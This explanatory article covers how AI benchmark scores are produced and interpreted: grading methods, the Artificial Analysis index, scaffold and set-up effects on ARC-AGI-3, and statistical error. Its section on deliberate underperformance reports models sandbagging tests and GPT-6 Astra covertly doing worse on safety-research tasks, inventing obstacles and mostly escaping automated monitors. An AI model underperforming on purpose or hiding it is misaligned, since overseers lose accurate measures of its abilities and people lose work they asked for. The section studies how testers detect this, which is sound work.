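# Standardised benchmarks as evidence of what general-purpose AI models can and cannot do

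## What a benchmark is and how it produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. One benchmark might have two hundred multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and another might have seventy pieces of scientific work for a model to carry out at a computer. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers read them when choosing one. In *AI benchmarking* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre called benchmarks essential tools for developers and regulators, but also listed nine reasons to be careful with them.

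A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Each such product is a system, made up of the model and its instructions, data, tools, safeguards and users. The organisation that puts the system together is the system builder ("downstream provider" in EU law), and it usually gets the model from someone else. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant is a system, and the bank may have had no part in making the model inside it. Most decisions that people base on benchmark scores are about a system, even though most of the scores describe the model.

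### Why a general-purpose model needs a suite

Some AI systems do one job, such as a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers use datasets, testing a speech recogniser well requires a task that matches the real use and recordings that resemble those the product will receive. A general-purpose model has no single use to match, since people ask it to draft contracts, repair software and explain blood tests. Testers therefore sample its abilities by picking a number of tasks from the enormous range it might face. They run several benchmarks together, as a suite, and report the results side by side or as one number.

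A model's ranking on one benchmark can be quite different from its ranking on the whole suite. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests on other companies' models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a suite of nine benchmarks. Six models came first on at least one benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest, at 67%, on the test of work at a computer's command line, but its overall score was 46, twelve points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

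A pollster can draw names from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of everything a model might have to do. The choice of tests for a suite therefore depends on judgement and on which tests happen to exist. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that a fixed dataset cannot adequately represent "general" language understanding or reasoning, because performance apart from any real objective is not a task at all. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index has limits and may not apply to every use, but holds that it is a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other in existence. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Raji and colleagues' objection applies to reading an index as a measure of general intelligence, not to the more modest claim that one model did better than another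 on these nine kinds of work.

### From an ability to a published number

GPQA Diamond is a good example of how a benchmark produces a score because its items have a simple format. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Artificial Analysis included it in its index until September 2026, when the best models had almost no room left to improve on it.

A benchmark starts with an ability that somebody wants to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this the "measurement construct" in its July 2026 *Best Practice* guidance. It tells evaluators to define the construct before they run anything, and gives the ability to answer graduate-level science questions as an example. Question writers then write questions, called items, to test the ability. GPQA's Diamond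 set includes only questions that both of two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Suppose one item describes a chemical reaction and offers four possible products. The tester puts it in a prompt, the text that the model receives. In its prompt, Artificial Analysis tells the model to answer the question and finish with a line in the form "Answer: A", and gives no worked examples. The model then writes its response, which may be several pages of reasoning with the requested line at the end.

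A program then has to find the answer in the model's response, a step called answer extraction. It searches for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. If the model hasn't used that format, the program tries eight further patterns in turn, such as a letter in a mathematical box or a lone letter at the end. It takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself halfway is graded on the corrected answer. If extraction fails, even a correct answer scores zero. Grading is much simpler, since the program only checks the letter against the answer key and records 1 or 0.

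Averaging turns those marks into a score. If pᵢ is the mark for attempt i, and there are k attempts over all items and repeats, then

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

This is pass@1, the share of answers that are right on the first try. Other scoring rules measure other things. For a data analysis benchmark, Artificial Analysis counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right on all five attempts, reasoning that an analyst whose figures need re-checking is of little use. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would score 80% under pass@1 and about 33% under the five-attempt rule.

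The final step is to publish a short claim that model M scores a certain percentage on GPQA Diamond. The claim omits the prompt, the patterns used to extract the model's answers, and the fact that guessing alone would score 25%.

In an agent task, the model takes a long series of actions instead of giving a single answer. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as software engineering, data processing and security, the model works at a computer's command line. Because a language model only produces text, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. The scaffold passes the task to the model, which writes a command. The scaffold then runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 such steps. When the model has finished, a separate program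 runs a set of tests on the result in an environment that the model cannot access. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so an attempt that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.

Each model tries each task three times, so its score is the average of 198 marks. Guessing earns almost nothing. But besides the model, the score now depends on the scaffold, the step limit and the time allowed. These are part of the test set-up, which means everything that affects a score apart from the model and the items.

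### Kinds of grading

The simplest way to score an answer is exact match, which checks whether the letter a model gives is the one in the answer key. It is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it restricts a benchmark to questions with one short correct answer. Slightly more sophisticated programs can grade a wider range of answers. The grading server for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, accepts numbers, formulas and small programs, and runs the programs on test cases.

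Test-based grading suits tasks that leave a result to inspect. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office routines across simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A program then checks the state of those applications against objectives, which the model had to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. Breaking one guardrail reduces the task's score to zero. Such tests check only what their writers thought of, so code can pass them all and still be something no maintainer would accept. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of changes to real open-source projects, therefore adds a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for judging the work.

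Another language model usually applies the rubric. On short open answers, it checks whether "5/2" and "two and a half" are the same answer. On longer work, it checks each criterion separately or picks the better of two submissions. The rule for combining these judgements can affect the score as much as the judgements themselves. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and its headline score counts only attempts that meet every criterion. On a task with thirteen criteria, a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass about a quarter of the time.

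A model grader can be wrong, and it may favour answers from models in its own family. To reduce that bias, Artificial Analysis uses models from three developers as judges in its test of knowledge work. Replacing a grader can also change scores. When Artificial Analysis upgraded several graders and introduced a new version of one test in August 2026, scores on the index rose slightly and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The company attributed the rise to more robust grading.

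Human graders are slow and expensive, but testers still check other grading methods against them. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, in 2025, people from the relevant occupations compared the submissions without knowing who or what had produced them. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a panel of models makes the comparisons. The Network asks evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate pulls a benchmark towards what a machine can score, which may not be what people wanted to measure.

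### From ImageNet to agents

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009, gave researchers a large common test and became the basis of an annual contest in 2010. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and the result changed the direction of the field. GLUE, introduced in 2018, was a suite of nine language tasks whose scores were averaged into one. Researchers still trained a model on each task before testing it. With MMLU, introduced in 2020, they tested models without such training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law and medicine. For some years it was the standard measure of a model's breadth.

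Two projects in 2022 broadened testing further. BIG-bench collected 204 tasks from about 450 contributors, and many of the tasks were chosen to be too hard for the models of the time. Developers had until then each chosen their own set of tests, but Stanford's HELM ran 30 models under the same rules and reported robustness, bias and other qualities alongside accuracy. Agent benchmarks followed. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, models had to produce working fixes for 2,294 real problems reported in software projects, and the best model at first fixed about 2%. Terminal-Bench extended the idea to command-line work in general in 2025. Exam questions are now the smaller part of some suites. In the current Artificial Analysis index, for example, tests in which the model acts through tools carry 70% of the weight.

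### A suite in use: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, has four categories, each with a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis describes the nine tests as follows.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Items × attempts | Grading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce reports, spreadsheets and other files for simulated business projects lasting several weeks | 91 × 1 | Model judges, with rubrics and comparisons | 15% |
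| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out routines across simulated business applications | 657 × 1 | Program checks | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | 100 × 5 | Model judge; every criterion must pass | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software that a maintainer would accept | 132 × 3 | Tests, and a rubric with a model judge | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks at the command line | 66 × 3 | Tests | 10% |
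| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows from five groups of sciences | 70 × 3 | Tests | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | Grading server | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions on 42 topics, or admit to not knowing | 3,000 × 1 | Model grader | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 1,000 × 1 | Model grader | 10% |

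The index is the weighted average of the nine results. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. Multiplied by their weights, these scores contribute 6.9, 8.9, 6.1 and 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's index of 58. AA-Omniscience enters the average as two numbers, accuracy (weighted 10%) and the avoidance of false answers (5%). AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises with wins and falls with losses in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to its index.

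All models run under the same rules. The suite is in English and mostly text. Models that reason at length before answering may write as much as their developer permits, while others may write up to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The setting that controls randomness in the output is zero for models that do not reason and moderate for those that do, unless the developer recommends another. If a connection fails, the software retries up to 30 times. The publisher, Artificial Analysis, chooses how much weight each benchmark gets in the index, and it uses different weights in its finance and accounting index, where AA-Briefcase counts for 30%.

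The public sees a one-line result. On Artificial Analysis' page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the model at its highest effort setting scores 65, ranking first among 74. The full label is "Max, Default Fallback". Artificial Analysis noted in June that the fallback for the model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, was a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. A score listed under one model's name can therefore describe a system that includes another model.

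### What people infer from a score

In October GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which means that about 132 of 210 attempts at 70 tasks passed all their tests. Few readers want to know only that, and the first inference they draw is from the score to an ability. Part of this inference is statistical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items, which is less certain. The other part concerns what the score means. *Data and its (dis)contents*, following the linguist David Schlangen, argues that a task is evidence of a capability only if success depends on something that can be defined outside the task and carried over to others. A model might pass the 70 tasks because it is good at research, or because it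 is good at satisfying automated tests.

A second inference is from the model's ability to its performance in practice. A laboratory that adopts the model will run it with other tools and on messier data, for scientists who phrase their requests badly and miss some of its mistakes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool, useful when time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

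People then draw conclusions about risk, which depends on facts that no capability test measures: who can access the model, what they want to do with it, what safeguards are in place and how bad a failure would be. The same high score on a hacking benchmark implies a different level of risk for a model that anyone can download than for one that a company monitors and offers only to vetted customers.

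## How the test set-up changes the score, and what a low score shows

In the summer of 2026, three groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark, and got scores of 13%, 38% and 95%. Nobody retrained the model between tests, but the groups differed in what they let it remember between moves, what software they put around it, and whether it could replay a game after a poor result. Such a score depends on both the model and the test set-up, and anyone who reads it as a fact about the model alone can be badly wrong.

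### What a set-up consists of

The prompt is the simplest part of the test set-up. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and separators, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year, by up to 76 percentage points. Layout probably affects current models much less, but what a prompt says about the purpose of the work can still matter a good deal. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, described below, a change in the stated purpose coincided with a drop of more than a third in a leading model's score. Testers also revise their prompts. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, so scores from before and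 after that change come from slightly different tests.

The scaffold can matter far more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. The model's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of that gain may have come from reruns, since they replayed every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result.

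A scaffold can also contain so much human knowledge of a task that the score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder reported a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The score also depends on the budget, which covers how much a model may write, how long it may work and how much money the tester will spend. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-5.6's successor at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it acts. On the foundation's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its result at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model without hidden reasoning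 does more of its thinking in visible notes, which this set-up keeps, while it discards hidden reasoning. On a second set-up, which preserves the reasoning, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, so the effect of the budget depended almost entirely on the set-up.

Allowing a model to write more can even lower its score. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, scored 7.9% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On 93% of them, it repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. With its "thinking" mode off, the developer's default, the same model scored between 44% and 52%.

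Budgets also limit testing. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 games cost more than $10,000, ARC Prize's spending limit at the time, and the foundation then planned a strict limit for each game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that when a model fails to produce complete output, the remaining tasks count as wrong.

The last part is the number of attempts, and here the arithmetic is simple. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, it fails k tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

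chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try (p = 0.2), its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (k = 10) is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The same model therefore looks poor under pass@1 but excellent if one success in ten is enough. If all ten tries had to succeed, its chance would be about one in ten million. Which figure matters depends on the user. A programmer with good automated tests can discard nine failures and keep the one success, but a clerk who sends out payments can't.

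The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to the average over a benchmark gives figures that are too high. A model may average 20% because it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case ten tries add nothing. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model up to 250 tries at each of 300 software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, five tries would have been enough to reach 56%.

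### Fair comparison and best performance

A tester who wants to rank models has good reason to run them all in the same way, because otherwise a difference in score might reflect how much effort went into each scaffold. But a set-up that suits one model can handicap another, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has good reason to adapt everything to that model. Trying to get a model's best performance on a test is called elicitation. No single run can fully serve both aims, and this conflict became public with ARC-AGI-3.

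The benchmark consists of short turn-based games without instructions. At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it must work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it reports that people can solve all of them. The score compares how many actions the model and people needed, and 100% means that the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Critics pointed out at launch that the ratio is squared, so a model that solves a level in ten times as many actions as the baseline earns about 1% for it. A model can therefore solve some levels and still get a very low score. People don't typically score 100% either. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored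 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. The best verified result was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. All the models had the same system prompt and no custom scaffold. The Decoder reported that the foundation chose this set-up because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system around it, and because it believed a truly general AI should need no outside help with a new task. The Duke result supports this reasoning, since the hand-made scaffold did not help on a new game.

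Newer models did little better at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize does not publish.

OpenAI's staff found this strange, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They read through its attempts, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of the game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part, so the model lost its early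 discoveries.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

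OpenAI concluded that people who compare models should use the settings that developers use in practice. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its scores follow one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its diagnosis was convincing because it named specific faults and removing them had the expected effect. ARC Prize also had a point, because scores soon stop being comparable when each company picks its own test conditions.

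By September the foundation was running both versions. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes that the model writes. The adapted set-up, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels. It says the first measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the second measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

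Scores are sometimes reported without the set-up that produced them. At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software, and that ARC Prize had published both figures the same day. ARC Prize's own summary can also mislead. Its *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the set-up, and shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The listed scores rose by 92 points in eight weeks, but with both models on the standard set-up, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

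In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the adapted set-up, but it scored 70.3% on the standard one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard set-up, with 79% according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and 81.2% according to Faisal's report on the foundation's December results. The 97.72% on the foundation's results page is so much higher that it almost certainly comes from the adapted set-up.

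| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first under one set-up and third under the other. The standard set-up separates these models by about thirty points, while the adapted one leaves them within three points of each other. Using the standard set-up lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 17 to 19 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. Identical conditions therefore favour models that cope well without their hidden reasoning. This is a real but rather specific skill, and few customers need it because the products they buy usually preserve the reasoning. The adapted score is more useful to a system builder who plans to use a developer's own memory features, while the standard score is more useful to one who intends to run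 several companies' models through a single plain interface.

Neither result is an upper limit on what the model can do. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an environment where it could write and run code. There it built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. The foundation attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

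Open models gained from scaffolds too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, put a compressed open model into a coding scaffold where it tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of action and stored what it had learned in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, with a single graphics card, nine hours and no internet connection. Many open models on the foundation's results page score below 6%, but the comparison is loose because the models are different. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, none of them decisive alone.

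### From "failed" to "cannot"

The scores below 1% in March showed that those models, with that prompt and that memory, did very badly at learning unfamiliar games efficiently. The models that came out over the next few months could learn such games, though many people had taken the scores to show that language models couldn't learn them at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% on the semi-private games under the standard rules. In the scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built, it reached 99% on the public games, with Claude Fable 5 taking over wherever Opus 4.8 had scored below 80. Some of that success is due to the scaffold's designers, who could study the public games, but a scaffold can't draw out an ability that a model lacks entirely.

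If a model passes a task without having seen the answer beforehand, it can do that task under at least one set of conditions. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed under the conditions tested. Inability is one of several possible explanations, and a tester has to rule out the others before concluding that the model can't do the task.

Weak elicitation is the most common of these. The small Qwen model that scored 7.9% could do a good deal of competition mathematics, but someone who saw only that score would have concluded that it couldn't. One warning sign is a low score that conflicts with everything else known about a model. Such a conflict led OpenAI's staff to check the game logs.

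Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 54%, although it got 90% of the questions it answered right. On benchmarks of dangerous knowledge, where models with safeguards refuse most often, the score may reflect refusals more than knowledge. Testers who want to measure ability need to count refusals separately and, where they can, run a version of the model without the safeguards.

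Some items are impossible because a question lacks necessary information or a puzzle has no solution. A wrong answer key also lowers the score, by marking correct answers as failures. The best-known case of an impossible item comes from a paper by researchers at Apple.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, without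 tools.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team argued that these models had run into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

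*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised three objections. First, long solutions ran up against the limit on output, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. Second, in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, the Apple team used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs. Those cases have no solution, but the team gave models a score of zero for not solving them. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said that the comment had begun as a joke, written with an AI model's help, and that it contained errors.

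The objection about River Crossing was correct, and it invalidates the results for six or more pairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions and found that models could solve puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

The objection about length is much weaker. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. The limit would matter only from about twelve or thirteen disks. Yet on ten disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, long before it reached the limit. Varela and colleagues also found that models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could give the solution in stages. So the finding that still holds is that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of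 moves by hand.

That is a much smaller claim than the paper's title suggests. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes seven disks in about 28% of attempts and ten disks in about one attempt in 29,000. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Apple team saw the same model go wrong after about four moves of a small, solvable River Crossing puzzle. The finding that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles also still stands, though people disagree about whether the models were giving up or sensibly declining to write out thousands of moves.

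Later work undermined the claim that these failures show a general inability to reason. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave reasoning models a code interpreter and a scratchpad, and the models then outperformed ordinary models at every level of difficulty. People also make mistakes when they write out a thousand moves by hand, and nobody concludes from this that they can't understand the puzzle. The barrier to general reasoning looks even less fundamental now that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result Faisal mentions alongside the ARC scores.

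### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also score low because it isn't trying. Apollo Research (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, found that some models did worse on a simple arithmetic test when a high score would have had unwelcome consequences for them. That situation was artificial and designed to provoke the behaviour. A case from November 2026 is closer to ordinary work.

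OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) began with complaints from staff who had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other, without saying that it was holding back. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

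The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the comparison, which counts against the explanation that safety tasks are just harder and that the framing made these ones harder too. The lower score also looked ordinary, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on benchmarks. A tester who had run only the safety version would have seen a model complete 10% of a difficult set of items and had no reason to suspect anything. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company found the gap by running the same kind of work under two descriptions and comparing the results, a check that few benchmarks include.

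It is unclear how far this affects published scores. The study covered one model and one area of work, and its six-point difference is small compared with the effects of scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3. But unlike a bad scaffold, deliberate underperformance by a model cannot be fixed with better tools. Developers also have a motive for low scores on dangerous abilities, because such scores can spare them some obligations.

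### When a claimed limit is credible

To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers first need to make a serious attempt to get it to succeed. They need to try several prompts, the developer's recommended settings, suitable tools and more than one level of effort, and to read the transcripts. ARC Prize and OpenAI both read through failed games, and OpenAI discovered the missing memory that way. A limit is much more believable if several competent teams have tried to raise the score and it has stopped rising than if one team ran a default configuration once. To guard against deliberate underperformance, testers can compare results on matched tasks with different stated purposes, as OpenAI did.

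Testers also need to repeat each task more times than people tend to expect. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After a hundred straight failures, it could still be about 3%, and a model with a 3% success rate would probably succeed at least once in another hundred tries. A tester should therefore make at least as many attempts as a determined user could.

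The items also need checking, and the best way is to have people solve them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation kept a task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, only if at least two members of the public had solved it independently. If the Apple team had required a known solution for each River Crossing puzzle, it would have excluded the impossible ones from its results.

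Finally, a limit should come with a safety margin, because elicitation continues after the test. The tester has a few weeks, while users may have years and will invent scaffolds that nobody had thought of during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13% to 95% within weeks of its release, with no change to the model. Suppose that a company had decided that a score of 50% on some other test would call for stronger safeguards, and had measured 13%. A gain of that size would have put the model well above the threshold, even though the margin had looked comfortable. The margin matters most when a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, and its size should depend on how much other people's scaffolds have raised earlier models' scores on similar tasks.

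## Sampling error, repeat runs and wrong answer keys

Even when the test set-up is identical, a model's score depends partly on luck. A different set of 198 science questions, just as hard on average, would have suited the model a little better or a little worse, and a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Testers can estimate the size of these errors statistically and reduce them by collecting more data. More data does not correct the errors caused by a wrong answer key or a faulty grader.

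### How far a score can be off by chance

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. Its mark is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average mark is p. The variance of a mark, meaning its average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score:

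standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 65% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 198), or about 3.4 percentage points. About 95% of chance errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so the 95% confidence interval is 65% plus or minus 6.6 points, or roughly 58% to 72%. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

Now suppose a rival model scores 70% on the same benchmark. If the two results are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 3.3²), about 4.7 points. Dividing the five-point lead by 4.7 gives a z-score of about 1.1. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96, because two equally good models would differ by that much only one time in twenty. They would differ by five points or more almost 30% of the time.

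That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions and probably struggled with many of the same ones. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two marks on each item, so that the difficulty the models share cancels out. With r for the correlation between the models' marks,

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If the correlation r is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.3 points and z rises to about 1.5, which is still not significant. With these scores and this correlation, the models would get different marks on only about 44 of the 198 items. The higher scorer would be right on 27 of them and the other model on 17. A fair coin tossed 44 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point lead, testers would need about 690 items.

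Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish the standard error and the number of questions beside each score, and use paired differences to compare models. Counting which model wins more tests can mislead. In an invented example, "Galleon" scores 2.5 points higher than "Dreadnought" on a mathematics test, but about three points lower on a programming test and 2.7 lower on a multilingual one. Only the mathematics difference is statistically significant. That test has 5,000 questions, while the programming test has only 164. According to Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of 445 benchmark articles. Readers can estimate the standard error themselves from a score and the number of questions, but a paired comparison requires the marks on each question.

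### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that items are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages. Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this by adding a term for how strongly the scores within each group are correlated. When Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled.

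A rule from survey research gives the approximate size of the effect. If each group has m items, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

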